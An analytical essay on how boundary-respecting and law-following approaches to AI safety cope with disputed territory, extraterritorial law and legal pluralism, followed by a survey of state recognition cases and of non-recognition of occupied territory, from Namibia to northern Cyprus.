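# Disputed territories, extraterritorial law and legal pluralism as problems for boundary-respecting AI

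## What respecting boundaries asks of an AI, and what it assumes

Some researchers hope to make AI safe by building systems that respect boundaries, where a boundary is whatever separates the inside of a living system (a cell, a person, a state) from its surroundings. Others hope to build systems that obey the law. Both approaches require someone to know whose boundary or whose law applies, and in many places people disagree about that. Governments claim the same territory, states make laws for people who live in other states, and indigenous or customary authorities govern people whom a state also governs.

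Suppose a homeowner asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, to enter her house in her town's land register. Two governments claim the town. The one whose police patrol it confiscates unregistered houses, while the other, whose claim most foreign states accept, prosecutes people who register their houses. The homeowner breaks one government's law whether or not the agent files the form.

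### Boundaries as Critch defines them

The AI researcher Andrew Critch did the most to make boundaries a topic in AI safety. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, argues that utility theory and game theory mostly leave out the fact that living systems need boundaries and work to maintain them. He uses "boundary" to mean something like a physical or cognitive membrane whose location is not just the system's own opinion. His examples are a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall, the separation between two social groups that avoid each other, and a national border. He counts a country as a living system even when its government is internally divided.

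The formal definition followed three months later in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. Critch describes the complete state of the world at a given moment as W and splits it into four parts:

- V, the viscera, is the inside of the living system.
- A, the active boundary, holds the features that the inside mainly controls. The system acts through them.
- P, the passive boundary, holds the features that the surroundings mainly control. The system perceives through them.
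- E, the environment, is the rest of the world.

He requires the split to be bijective, meaning that each state of the world corresponds to exactly one combination of V, A, P and E. The four parts therefore cover everything that matters without counting anything twice. They need not be regions of space. For a country, V could contain the residents and institutions, A the embassies' messages and the army's movements, and P the customs posts and visa counters.

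In the ideal case the environment reaches the inside only through P. Critch calls any shortfall from this ideal infiltration, and measures it as

Infil = Agg over t ≥ 0 of I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

I(X; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing Y improves a prediction of X for someone who already knows Z. Agg is a rule for combining the time steps, such as the average or the maximum. Suppose an observer knows everything about the current state of the inside and both halves of the boundary, and wants to predict the inside and its actions a moment later. If seeing the environment would improve the prediction, something is getting in by a route other than the passive boundary. If it never would, infiltration is zero. Exfiltration is the corresponding measure of what leaks from the inside to the outside without passing through the system's actions.

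In the last part of Critch's definition, a living system follows a decision rule that takes V, A and P as inputs and produces the next V and A, and by following it the system maintains its own boundary. Such a rule can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. The decision rule also lets Critch distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. Two paramecia that open their membranes to exchange DNA cross each other's boundaries, but neither violates the other, because each opens by its own decision rule. The counterpart for a state would be foreign inspectors invited in by the government, and in that case it matters who the government is.

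### A minimal safety condition

David Dalrymple (davidad) built the idea into his Open Agency Architecture, in which people keep a very capable AI in a box and take out only plans for limited tasks that they have verified to meet certain safety criteria. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) collects his statements on what the criteria should be. He conjectures that possible futures have a set of features, intelligible to humans, that can all feasibly be kept near zero, and that doing so would make existential safety very probable. Boundary violations are his leading candidates for these features. He calls this the deontic sufficiency hypothesis because, if it is true, a list of prohibitions would suffice for this basic kind of safety.

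Requiring an AI to respect boundaries is appealing because nobody has to write down human values for it. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023), a post that davidad endorsed, takes the term "MVP" from software, where a "minimum viable product" is a first version with only the essentials. But the condition leaves a lot out. According to one explanation of the plan in the compilation, people probably could not use such a system to prevent deaths from cancer, since a tumour grows inside the boundary, though they could use it against violence and pandemics. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), davidad agreed that clean water and clean air would need their own specifications.

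He also agreed there that he meant the boundaries of moral patients (beings whose welfare matters for its own sake), namely humans, to some degree animals and plants, and "maybe nations, institutions, and other things". Including nations matters because a system that guards borders can't stay out of the question of who governs the homeowner's town. If it guarded only bodies, it mostly could, since no rival claims her skin as part of its own body. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* does include nations, listing a nation defending its borders alongside a bacterium and a human mind.

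### Two claimants, two divisions

Critch defines his division for one living system at a time. The implications for contested territory are an inference from his definition and should not be attributed to him or davidad.

North is the government that patrols the town, and South is its rival. In both North's division of the world and South's, the homeowner, her house and the register lie in V, the state's inside. Each division is consistent by itself, because it covers everything and counts nothing twice. But an agent that has to respect both states at once runs into trouble when it tries to fit them into a single division. If it puts the town inside both states, it counts the town twice. If it puts the town inside only one, it takes that state's side. It could instead put the town in the environment, which would keep the division consistent, but then it would be treating the town as foreign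 to both states, although each regards the town as its own territory.

Whether filing the homeowner's form crosses a boundary depends on which country's claim the agent accepts. Under North's claim, the form goes through a normal channel, the land office counter, and crosses nothing, but under South's it changes the record of ownership inside the country through an office that South never opened. The agent could decline to file. According to a reply in the discussion under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, withholding a benefit does not pierce a boundary. On that view, refusing leaves both borders intact, though the homeowner loses her house. An agent that already runs the town's waterworks can't avoid the problem by refusing, because it has to take somebody's instructions about the pumps.

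Comparing infiltration under the two divisions would tend to favor North, whichever side has the better claim, because North's police and registrars largely determine what happens in the town tomorrow. In South's division, those officials belong to the environment and affect the town without passing through any channel of South's, so South's infiltration is high. A high reading could mean that the boundary is badly drawn and the town never belonged inside South, or that the town does belong there and North has violated the boundary. The formula gives the same number in either case. Worse, a conqueror's own infiltration should fall as its hold on the town grows firmer, so an AI that located borders by looking for low infiltration would come to treat a successful conquest as a border to respect. Its designers could freeze the borders at some earlier date, but then the choice of date would decide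 the dispute.

How much of this is a flaw in the theory depends on how objective anyone expected boundaries to be. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plain-language account of Critch's model, states as its main premise that outsiders can observe a meaningful causal separation between humans and their environment. That seems close enough to true for human bodies, but a commenter under the 2024 exchange with davidad doubted it for political units. The commenter argued that where the sovereignty of communities is at stake, somebody has to choose among several possible boundaries, and culture, local law and custom shape the choice. The commenter suggested building systems to match whatever boundaries the law currently protects. That is sensible advice for most of the world, but it doesn't settle which border to respect in the homeowner's town, where North's law protects one and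 South's law another.

Consent does not solve this problem. Another critic, commenting on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, argued that once many agents' membranes overlap, the approach relies entirely on implied consent and the membranes add nothing. Two governments that claim the same town have overlapping membranes of this kind, and they disagree about which of them may consent on the town's behalf.

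### Where each party can fall back

Critch also puts boundaries to work in bargaining theory, and there he comes nearer to a procedure for finding them. Standard solutions to a bargaining problem start from a disagreement point, the payoff that each party gets if talks break down, and they treat it as a constant. Critch objects that it stays constant only if something shields it from what happens during the talks. For many people that something is a home to go back to. To find a party's protected fallback position, he asks three questions in order, going on to the next only when the answer is no:

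1. Is there already a physical boundary around each party, and is it strong?
2. Is there a social convention that protects the boundary?
3. Would the parties have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew what position they would occupy?

He labels this part of his essay "research ideas". Applied to a single territory, the questions can have three different answers. If North has dug trenches on the far side of the town, the town is on North's side of the physical barrier. If a treaty upholds an older border, the town belongs to South by convention. It is hard to know what the two would have agreed to if neither had known its own position, though a vote among the residents seems at least as likely as either border.

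Critch's procedure stops at the first question answered yes, and it considers fortifications such as trenches before treaties. That order makes sense for working out what a party can actually fall back on if it walks away. But an AI that used it to decide whose authority to respect would defer to whoever had fortified a line, regardless of any treaty.

### Law-following AI

If boundaries between states are partly a matter of law, an AI might do better to follow the law directly. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that designers build AI agents for high-stakes settings, especially government, to comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, such as the core of constitutional and criminal law. The agent would stay loyal to its principal (the person or body it acts for) but refuse to do anything illegal on the principal's behalf.

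They defend this mainly as an alternative to value-alignment, in which the developer picks the system's ethical constraints. Developers are a narrow slice of humanity, and their choices provoke resentment. The article cites Google's Gemini image generator, which in early 2024 produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers of 1943. They say law has four advantages over such choices. In a republic, it has more legitimacy than any other single source of values. People largely agree that it is found in the constitution, statutes, regulations and court decisions. Its rules tend to be much clearer than ethical maxims. And it has established procedures for settling disputes about its meaning, which ethics lacks. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) restates these four points.

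This is a good argument inside a functioning state, but each advantage belongs to a particular legal system, and the homeowner's town has two. The residents may have voted for neither government. North and South each have their own courts and authoritative texts, and the texts may be perfectly clear, but neither side's include the other's. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an agent act on its prediction of how a court would rule, much as American federal judges estimate what a state's highest court would say. Those judges already know which state's law they are applying. An agent in the town could predict the rulings of both supreme courts perfectly and still not know which to follow, and any rule for choosing between them would have to be neutral between the claimants or favour one.

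Murder and fraud are presumably crimes under both governments, so an agent that kept to the core of criminal law would rarely have to choose between them. Constitutional law is harder, because the two constitutions define the country's territory differently.

O'Keefe and colleagues write about American public policy, and unsurprisingly, none of the ten open questions in their research agenda is about which country's law an agent should follow. They do ask which laws it should follow, but they are distinguishing laws by seriousness, from murder to jaywalking. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) raise the question of country in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, and list candidates such as the place where the system operates or where its user lives. But a place identifies a legal system only if a single government claims authority over it.

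### Three forms of the problem

Lawyers distinguish title, the legal entitlement to a territory, from effective control, the actual power to govern it. If most foreign states are right about the town, South has title and North has effective control, and neither fact negates the other. A legal order is a body of norms with its own ways of making, applying or enforcing them, and it can exist without the backing of a state.

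Jurisdiction, a state's authority over people and things, comes in three kinds: the authority to make rules, to judge cases, and to enforce rules and judgments, for example by seizing property or making arrests. A state can have some of these without the others. South makes rules for the town and its courts may try the homeowner in her absence, but only North can send an officer to her door. A court that has the power to judge a case also doesn't necessarily apply its own country's law. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) calls the distinction between which court may hear a case and which country's law governs it foundational, and says an AI must be able to draw it.

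Authority can be contested in different ways. One is through rival claims to the same place. In the town, North and South each claim all three kinds of jurisdiction, and each denies that the other has any.

A bank can face a conflict of laws even when nobody disputes a border. Suppose its home state requires it to serve a certain customer, and a foreign state forbids banks everywhere from doing so. The disagreement is about how far the foreign state's power to make rules extends. That state may be able to enforce its rule only against what the bank owns in its territory. In Critch's terms, the two states' insides do not overlap, but one state is steering conduct inside the other.

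Legal orders can also conflict within a single state. A family's land might pass to all the children under the civil code but stay with the mother's lineage under their community's custom. Both legal orders apply to the same people, and the customary one may not depend on the state for its validity. The community is a living system with its own boundary inside a larger system. A commenter on the 2023 compilation had similar cases in mind when he objected that no single prohibition on crossing boundaries could resolve conflicts among so many partitions of the world at so many levels.

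A rule that works for one of these cases can fail for another. "Follow the law of the place where you act" gives the bank a clear answer but gives the homeowner none. It gives the family a clear answer only if "the law of the place" means the state's law, which the community may dispute.

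## How states and courts decide who counts as a state or a government

North and South, the two claimants to the homeowner's town, are both established states that disagree only about where their border runs. In many other disputes, outsiders disagree about whether a claimant is a state, or about which of two rival bodies is a state's government. Foreign governments take a position on these questions through recognition, which is one state's formal acceptance that another entity is a state or that a body is a state's government.

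Recognition lets a government open an embassy, claim immunity from lawsuits, and draw on the money its state keeps in foreign banks. Foreign ministries usually decide whom to recognise, though courts and arbitrators sometimes have to. They may consider facts such as who commands the police and who collects the taxes, but they differ a good deal in which facts they consider, and some consider almost none.

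### The Montevideo criteria

The standard criteria for statehood come from the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933), a treaty among governments in the Americas. A state should have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. The criteria set no minimum population and leave out how the government came to power and how it treats people. In *Challenges Facing the Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (2024), Vijai Kumar criticises the criteria as rigid and considers how self-determination, a people's right to decide its own political status, relates to them.

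Lawyers disagree about whether an entity that meets the criteria is a state before other states recognise it. On the declaratory view it is, and recognition only acknowledges this. On the constitutive view it becomes a state when other states recognise it.

The *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* takes the declaratory view. Under Article 3, a state's political existence does not depend on recognition, and a state may defend itself even before anyone recognises it. The best argument for this view is that, if it were false, neighbours could refuse to recognise an entity and the rules against invading states would then neither protect it nor bind it.

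The main difficulty is that nobody is responsible for checking whether an entity meets the criteria. The fourth criterion, capacity for foreign relations, is also partly circular, because it depends on whether other states will deal with the entity. And some entities have met the criteria fairly well without being accepted as states. Rhodesia, whose white minority government declared independence from Britain in 1965, had a population, a territory and a working administration, but no state recognised it. A defender of the declaratory view can add an unwritten criterion about lawful origins, but applying it requires a legal judgment that states will also disagree about.

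The constitutive view starts from this lack of a judge. Only other states can decide, and most of the benefits of statehood (treaties, embassies, a seat at the United Nations) depend on their cooperation. But they decide separately, so the same entity can be a state for Brazil and not for Japan, and the theory has no threshold for how many recognitions are enough. Hersch Lauterpacht, its best-known defender, tried to repair this in 1947 by arguing that states have a legal duty to recognise any entity that meets the criteria. Governments have mostly not accepted such a duty. If they did, recognition would depend almost entirely on whether an entity met the criteria, and the two views would be hard to tell apart.

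### Taiwan and Palestine

Taiwan has a population, a territory and a government that controls all of it, but very few states recognise it. Twelve countries had formal diplomatic relations with it in October 2026 (Blanchard, 2026, *US says it opposes Chinese ‘coercion’, after Belize, Paraguay ministers sanctioned*). China, which regards Taiwan as one of its provinces, had just sanctioned ministers from two of them, Belize and Paraguay. The number was still twelve in November, though some Paraguayan politicians wanted to switch relations to China (Blanchard, *Ties with Paraguay unaffected, Taiwan says after president resigns*).

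On the declaratory view, Taiwan looks like a state. It has some capacity for foreign relations. Huljak (2026), in *A table, not a seat*, describes how in September 2026 it launched the World Alliance for Disaster Management, which President Lai Ching-te called the first intergovernmental organisation Taiwan had founded in 55 years. The constitutive view has more trouble explaining Taiwan's status. The last country to withdraw recognition from Taiwan was Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 inhabitants, in 2024, and it is hard to believe that this made Taiwan any less of a state.

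James Crawford, who wrote a leading treatise on the creation of states, had a different reason for doubting that Taiwan is a state. He argued that an entity has to claim to be a state, and that Taiwan, whose formal name is the Republic of China, had never clearly claimed to be separate from China. In October 2026 its premier, Cho Jung-tai, counted the Republic of China among sovereign and independent states. That meets Crawford's objection only if "the Republic of China" means the island rather than a rival government of all China. Countries that have formal ties with Taipei could likewise be recognizing either one.

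Palestine has the reverse problem. Ten countries, including France, Britain, Canada and Australia, recognised it in September 2025, bringing the total to around 157 UN members, more than four-fifths, according to The Times of Israel's *A year after Western recognition, Palestinians see little progress toward statehood*. *Palestine Gains Recognition While Losing the Land for a State* (Jaura, 2026) puts the total at around 160 governments. In December 2026, a co-host of a ministerial meeting on the two-state solution still gave the proportion as four in five (The Jakarta Post, *A renewed vision for Palestine*, 2026). Palestine has been a non-member observer state at the UN since 2012, but the United States can veto full membership.

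The government that these states recognise controls little. Israel restricts movement in the West Bank and raids its towns, and according to The Jakarta Post, it advanced plans for nearly 28,000 settlement units there in 2025 alone. Jaura writes that rival Palestinian authorities have run Gaza and the West Bank since Fatah and Hamas split. The last legislative election was in January 2006. Libnanews' *Palestina* reports that President Mahmoud Abbas promised another for November 2026 but postponed it to 11 September 2027, and that eight foreign ministers asked him in late November to bring it forward.

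On a strict reading of the Montevideo criteria, Palestine lacks an effective government. Supporters of its statehood can answer that occupation causes most of its government's weakness, and that a state survives being overrun by a foreign army, as Kuwait did in 1990. But Kuwait was already a state when Iraq invaded, so they must also argue that a people with a right to self-determination needs less control to become a state than a secessionist region does. I think most governments that recognise Palestine rely on something like this argument, whether or not they say so.

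### Tinoco

When the dispute is about who governs an existing state, the simplest approach is to ask who is actually in charge. William Howard Taft, the American chief justice, took this approach in 1923 as sole arbitrator in the *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims* (published by the United Nations), better known as the Tinoco arbitration. Federico Tinoco seized power in Costa Rica in January 1917, then won an election and introduced a new constitution. According to Quimbee's *Tinoco Claims Arbitration (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)*, he governed relatively peacefully and no other government tried to assert control.

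After Tinoco's fall, the new government annulled his contracts. These included an oil concession to a British company and dealings with the Royal Bank of Canada, and Britain brought a claim on behalf of both firms. Costa Rica argued that Tinoco's regime was never a government because he had violated the earlier constitution. It also argued that Britain had refused to recognise him, so it could not now rely on his regime having been a government.

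Taft rejected both arguments. A government that has established itself and runs a peaceful de facto administration need not conform to the previous constitution, as Casebriefs summarises the holding, and it does not lose that status because other states refuse to recognise it. Taft treated non-recognition as evidence whose weight depended on the reason for it. A refusal based on doubts that a regime controls the country gives an arbitrator reason to doubt it too, but a refusal based on disapproval of how the regime took power, as in the United States' response to Tinoco, shows little about control.

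Britain won on this point but lost the case. The *Annual Digest of Public International Law Cases*, as reposted by Probe International, describes the bank's transactions as out of the ordinary, "full of irregularities", and made when Tinoco's popularity was failing. The oil concession violated Tinoco's own constitution. So a regime in control can bind its state, but its bargains with foreigners may not survive unless they are ordinary transactions that comply with the regime's own rules.

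### Venezuela's gold

National courts often aren't free to consider control in this way. According to Conventus Law, the Bank of England held about $1.95 billion of Venezuelan gold, and a gold swap had produced about $120 million more. Two boards claimed to speak for the Central Bank of Venezuela, one appointed by Nicolás Maduro, who ran the country, and the other by Juan Guaidó, the opposition leader who declared himself interim president in 2019.

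In *"Maduro Board" v "Guaidó Board"* (2021), the UK Supreme Court relied on what the British government had said rather than on who governed in Caracas. The court explained that recognising foreign states, governments and heads of state is a matter for the executive, and that courts accept the executive's statement as conclusive. Lawyers call this the one voice principle. The executive had recognised Guaidó as president, which necessarily meant that it did not recognise Maduro. The Maduro board's lawyers had hoped to use an older distinction that would let Britain recognise one man as the lawful president and the other as the president in fact. The court thought that this distinction was now unlikely to be of any use in British courts.

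Guaidó's board did not win outright. Linklaters' *Supreme Court upholds in part the appeal of the Guaidó Board* explains that the act of state doctrine stopped English judges from deciding for themselves whether Guaidó's appointments were lawful under Venezuelan law. But Venezuela's supreme tribunal had struck down the appointments, and the Maduro board could rely on those judgments if they met the ordinary English requirements for recognising a foreign judgment. The case went back to a lower court to decide whether they did.

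In 2023 the Court of Appeal refused to recognise the rulings of Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal of Justice. Deka Chambers' *Should the judgments of the Venezuelan Supreme Tribunal of Justice be recognised* (2023) explains that the rulings depended on Maduro being president, but Britain had recognised Guaidó at around the time they were made, so accepting them would have breached the one voice principle. Britain recognised neither man by the time of the court's decision, but the Guaidó board's appointments still stood because Britain had earlier recognised Guaidó.

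If a court in a country that recognised Maduro had applied the same rule to the same facts, it would have had to reach the opposite result. The rule is therefore a poor guide to who governs Venezuela, though that was never its purpose. Taft worked for neither side and had to decide whether a fallen regime had bound its state, whereas the British judges belonged to one state and had to decide who could give orders about property in London. When courts and the foreign ministry speak with one voice, a bank does not have to obey a president in court whom the ministry rejects.

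When the executive takes no position on whether a group is a government, English judges look at how much control the group has. Britain announced in 1980 that it would generally stop recognising governments, though it would still recognise states. In *Republic of Somalia v Woodhouse Drake & Carey*, an early 1990s case about the money from a cargo of rice, the judge therefore had to decide for himself whether a Somali faction was the government. He considered whether it had come to power constitutionally, how much of the country it administered and how stably, and what dealings Britain had with it. How widely other states recognised it mattered only in marginal cases. He decided that the faction was not the government.

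### Title and administration in Burkina Faso/Mali

Border disputes between recognised states sometimes reach the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, but only when both sides agree to its jurisdiction. Burkina Faso and Mali, two former French colonies that became independent in 1960, asked it to draw part of their frontier. In *Frontier Dispute* (1986), a chamber of five judges applied uti possidetis juris, the principle that new states inherit the administrative lines that existed at independence, so a line French officials had drawn between two districts became an international border.

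Spanish America used the principle first, in the nineteenth century. Quimbee's *Frontier Dispute Case (Burkina Faso/Mali)* recounts that members of the Organization of African Unity pledged at Cairo in 1964 to respect the frontiers they had at independence. The chamber compared the inherited line to a photograph of the territory at independence. The principle was meant to keep newly independent states from fighting over frontiers after the colonial power left.

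The photograph is sometimes blurred, and the parties then point to who governed which village. The chamber set out how this evidence relates to title. Rearranged as questions, its ranking runs as follows:

1. Does either state have a legal title to the area? If neither does, the judges must take actual administration into account.
2. If there is a title, does it show exactly where the line runs? If it does not, administration can play an essential part in showing how people understood the title in practice.
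3. If the title is clear, who administers the area? If the holder of the title does, its administration merely confirms its right. If another state does, the holder of the title still has the better claim.

Under this procedure, a state can lose an area it has administered well for a long time. The chamber was most concerned with how colonial officials had administered the area before independence, so neither country could do much for its case by sending in police afterwards. The chamber found no evidence to settle the boundary at Soum, a seasonal pool, so it divided the pool between the two countries as a matter of fairness.

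Sumner found much the same ranking in a *Duke Law Journal* study of the court's land-boundary cases. States appeal to nine kinds of justification, including geography, history and shared culture. None decides every case, but the court prefers treaties, then uti possidetis, then effective control.

Applying uti possidetis requires a date, and the parties may disagree only about which one to use. Somaliland, a former British protectorate in the Horn of Africa, became independent on 26 June 1960 and joined the former Italian colony to its south a few days later to form Somalia. It declared its independence again in 1991. On 26 June 1960 it was a separate country, recognised by 35 states according to *Somaliland* (Schetzer, 2026), a piece for an Australian pro-Israel advocacy group. A week later it was part of a united Somalia. Somaliland can therefore rely on the first date and Somalia on the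 second, and both can say that they are respecting colonial borders.

An opinion in a later International Court of Justice case criticised the court for treating uti possidetis and the African pledge of 1964 as interchangeable. The two do seem different, because a pledge to leave existing frontiers alone commits neighbours to respect them but doesn't help a judge decide which of two French maps shows the frontier.

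### Following control or following title

The argument for treating whoever controls a territory as its government is that someone has to be responsible for the people who live there. Residents need their marriages registered and their water treated, and only the body in control can do this. Foreigners need to know whose signature binds the country. Treating everything a regime does as invalid harms residents and people who dealt with it in good faith, while the regime itself may be barely affected. Taft's position was strong because Tinoco's was the only government Costa Rica had, so a foreigner with business there had nobody else to deal with.

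People object that invaders and coup leaders acquire control by force, so if control brings legal rights, anyone strong enough can create rights for himself. The reply is that control can bring responsibility without entitlement. Holding North liable for poisoned water in the town does not concede the town to North. This reply works well for liabilities but less well for the homeowner's registration, because a land register that other countries accept lets North do some of the ordinary work of a lawful government, and after thirty years of this its rule may look lawful to everyone.

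Those who decide by legal title want to keep states from gaining by conquest. States already have a duty not to recognize conquest as lawful, with exceptions for the sake of residents. Relying on title also lets borders stay the same when armies move. For example, Nigeria administered the Bakassi peninsula on the Gulf of Guinea, and most of the people there were Nigerian, but in 2002 the International Court of Justice awarded it to Cameroon, largely because of a colonial treaty of 1913. Nigeria withdrew its troops within a few years.

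One objection to following legal title is that most titles have force somewhere in their history. Britain and Germany did not consult the fishermen of Bakassi when they made the 1913 treaty, and uti possidetis turns the internal administrative lines of empires into permanent borders. Its defenders can concede this and still argue that reopening every border with an unjust origin would cause more wars than it would end. That is probably right for Africa in 1964, but it is a claim about peace rather than about who deserves what. A harder objection is that following title can leave residents with an official government that can do nothing for them, while outsiders refuse to deal with the government that is in control. The Guaidó board, for example, could not run the central bank in Caracas, even though it could ask an English court for Venezuela's gold.

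### Recognition as a political choice

Whether governments recognise a state depends only loosely on the facts about it, as Somaliland shows. Somaliland has run its own elections, security forces and currency since 1991, according to Valente's *Somaliland's New Moment*, but no UN member recognised it until Israel did on 26 December 2025. Jewish Insider's *Why Israel recognized Somaliland* (2026) found that nothing in Somaliland's governance had changed that year. Israel, however, now needed a partner across the water from Yemen, where the Houthis, an Iran-backed militia, had been firing missiles at it. The Standard's *Why Israel's recognition of Somaliland is about political alliances, not legal principles* gives the same explanation in its title.

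Somalia, Turkey and the African Union condemned the decision. The United States said it still regarded Somaliland as part of Somalia. However, its deputy representative at the UN accused the Security Council of double standards for objecting to this recognition but not to the recognition of Palestine. In October, The Rio Times' *Somaliland Explained 2026* (2026) still described Somaliland as seeking recognition.

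The accusation of double standards is partly fair, since Somaliland meets the Montevideo criteria better than Palestine does. But a government can have a principled reason to recognise Palestine and not Somaliland. Recognising Somaliland takes territory away from Somalia, a UN member that objects. Israel also objects to a Palestinian state, but most governments regard the West Bank and Gaza as occupied territory to which Israel has no title. Schetzer praises Israel for recognising Somaliland, arguing that Somaliland meets the criteria and contrasting it with Palestine. But anyone who applies the criteria that strictly should also recognise Taiwan, and Israel does not.

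Recognition of Palestine was a political choice too. Britain announced in July 2025 that it would recognise a Palestinian state that September unless Israel agreed to a ceasefire in Gaza and took other steps. British recognition therefore depended on Israel's conduct, which is not one of the Montevideo criteria for statehood.

Hardly anyone disputes that the Taliban, who retook Afghanistan in 2021, control the country. Russia recognised their government in July 2025 and was still the only country to have done so in November 2026, according to IANS's *Taliban admin yet to gain global recognition, except from Russia*. Other governments' conditions for recognition concern how the Taliban govern rather than whether they are in control. These governments mostly want an inclusive cabinet, respect for human rights and fulfilment of the commitments that the Taliban made in their 2020 agreement with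 the United States. AFP's *Five years after return, Afghan Taliban builds diplomacy despite lack of recognition* (2026) reports that the rules that stop girls' schooling at age 12 are a particular obstacle.

Meanwhile, states and aid agencies deal with the Taliban much as they would with any government. China, the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan have accepted Taliban ambassadors without announcing recognition. In June 2026 a Taliban delegation went to Brussels to discuss the return of failed asylum seekers with 15 EU countries, none of which recognises the Taliban government. Most governments are withholding recognition out of disapproval, so by Taft's advice about evidence, their refusal should count for very little in judging who runs Kabul. But anyone who wants to know who may draw on Afghanistan's money in London has to ask the British government.

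## What outsiders may do in occupied and disputed territory

Governments that withhold recognition from the Taliban could lawfully grant it at any time. But when a state has taken territory by conquest, international law forbids all other states to accept the result as lawful, however long and however well the conqueror governs. People in the territory still marry, have children and sell goods, and outsiders have to decide how to treat the resulting documents.

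### The duty of non-recognition

The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, set out the duty in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often cite them. The United Nations' *Article 41. Particular consequences of a serious breach of an obligation* gives the text with the Commission's commentary. The duty arises only after a serious breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot opt out of it. Examples are the ban on aggression and a people's right to self-determination. A dispute over which colonial map shows the frontier does not involve such a breach, so outsiders have no duty to shun either side. In the homeowner's town, whether outsiders have the duty therefore depends on how North came to be there.

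Article 41 prohibits states from recognising the situation as lawful and from giving aid or assistance in maintaining it. According to the commentary, the ban on recognition includes acts that merely imply it. When Iraq declared a "merger" with Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council told states to avoid any dealing that others might interpret as recognition, and no state accepted the annexation. Even the victim cannot release other states from the duty, because a conqueror could force it to consent.

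The ban on assistance covers conduct that implies no view about title. For example, it covers a government that denounces an annexation but supplies fuel for the annexing state's patrols.

Much contact remains lawful. The United Nations notes an International Court of Justice judgment that granting a state immunity from a lawsuit does not amount to accepting its conduct as lawful. It also notes a 2020 award in a case between Ukraine and Russia about the waters around Crimea. Ukraine relied on General Assembly resolutions, but the arbitrators did not think these prevented them from acknowledging a dispute over Crimea's status. Ukrainians may reasonably reply that calling Crimea "disputed" already concedes something to Russia. The arbitrators had to decide only whether they could hear the case, so their award is weak support for labelling Crimea "disputed" on a map.

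Article 41 binds states. The duty generally applies to private parties, such as a home buyer or a software company, only through national law, which varies by country.

### The Namibia exception

South Africa governed Namibia, a former German colony, under a League of Nations mandate. The UN ended the mandate in 1966, but South Africa stayed. In a 1971 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice concluded that South Africa's presence was illegal. It said other states had to avoid treaties in which South Africa claimed to act for Namibia, and economic dealings that might entrench South Africa's authority there.

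The court said that refusing to recognise South Africa's administration should not deprive Namibians of the advantages of international cooperation. South Africa's official acts in the territory were invalid, but the court exempted those that outsiders could not ignore without harming the people who lived there, such as the registration of births, deaths and marriages.

Suppose a South African registrar married a couple in Windhoek and they later moved to Sweden. If Sweden ignored the marriage, the wife might be unable to inherit from her husband, while South Africa would lose nothing. So the exception depends largely on who would be harmed if an act were ignored.

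Another reason births and marriages are easy cases is that any government of Namibia, lawful or not, would have recorded them, and nobody with a better claim to the country loses anything when Sweden accepts the certificate. Land is different because registering it to one person can deprive another of it.

The court introduced its three examples with "for instance", so the list is open, but it gave no test for acts that benefit both the inhabitants and the unlawful administration. In *Orams & Anor v Apostolides* (2006), Mr Justice Jack of the English High Court could say only that the exception covers such registrations and "perhaps other transactions" between people in the territory.

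### Remedies in northern Cyprus

The European Court of Human Rights has done the most to test how far the exception goes, in cases about northern Cyprus. In July 1974, after a coup that aimed to unite Cyprus with Greece, Turkey invaded the north of the island. Greek Cypriots had to leave much of the area, and Turkish Cypriots in the south moved north. The Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus (here "the northern administration"), declared in 1983, controls the area, but only Turkey recognises it.

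Titina Loizidou, a Greek Cypriot, owned land in northern Cyprus and could not return to it. Turkey answered her claim by citing Article 159 of the northern administration's constitution, which had transferred "abandoned" property to that administration. In *Loizidou v. Turkey* (1996), the Strasbourg court refused to give Article 159 any legal validity for the purposes of the European Convention on Human Rights. It held that Loizidou still owned the land and that Turkey was responsible for keeping her out. Turkey offered little justification, and the judges remarked, in a passage the High Court quotes, that nobody had explained how the need to rehouse displaced Turkish Cypriots could justify depriving her of all use of her land without compensation.

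The judges accepted the Namibia exception for births, deaths and marriages, but declined to develop a general theory about which of the northern administration's acts were legally valid.

Five years later, in *Cyprus v. Turkey* (2001), the judges held by ten votes to seven that people may, depending on the case, have to seek remedies from the courts in the north before complaining to Strasbourg. The majority reasoned that life goes on under an unlawful administration and that the residents are better off with courts than without them. This naturally extends the reasoning about Namibia as long as the person seeking the remedy lives in the north. Displaced Greek Cypriots could not go home at all, and the court found that they had no remedy to try there for their property.

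The Strasbourg court took the reasoning further in *Demopoulos v. Turkey* (2010). The northern administration had by then set up a commission that could return property to Greek Cypriots, exchange it for other property or pay compensation. The court held that Greek Cypriot owners had to use this commission before bringing a case. It said that letting Turkey correct wrongs it was responsible for did not indirectly legitimise the regime. It also thought that, 35 years after the owners left, ordering Turkey to return the land in every case risked being arbitrary. Owners who did not want to use the commission could wait for a political settlement.

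Critics object that this rewards the occupier. The Namibia exception was meant to protect inhabitants from the effects of non-recognition, but Turkey used the commission as a defence against people it had kept out. An owner who accepts compensation may also give up the land for good, in a transaction handled by the northern administration's own officials. And if returning land becomes harder to justify over time, an occupier gains by waiting.

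The best reply is that many owners would have been worse off without the commission, because thousands of people could have spent decades in Strasbourg's queue and Turkey would have had less reason to pay any of them. It is also hard to describe paying for a wrong as profiting from it. These points answer the complaint that the commission exists, but not the one about time. Whatever the judges intended, an occupier could learn from *Demopoulos* that holding land for 35 years improves its chances of keeping it.

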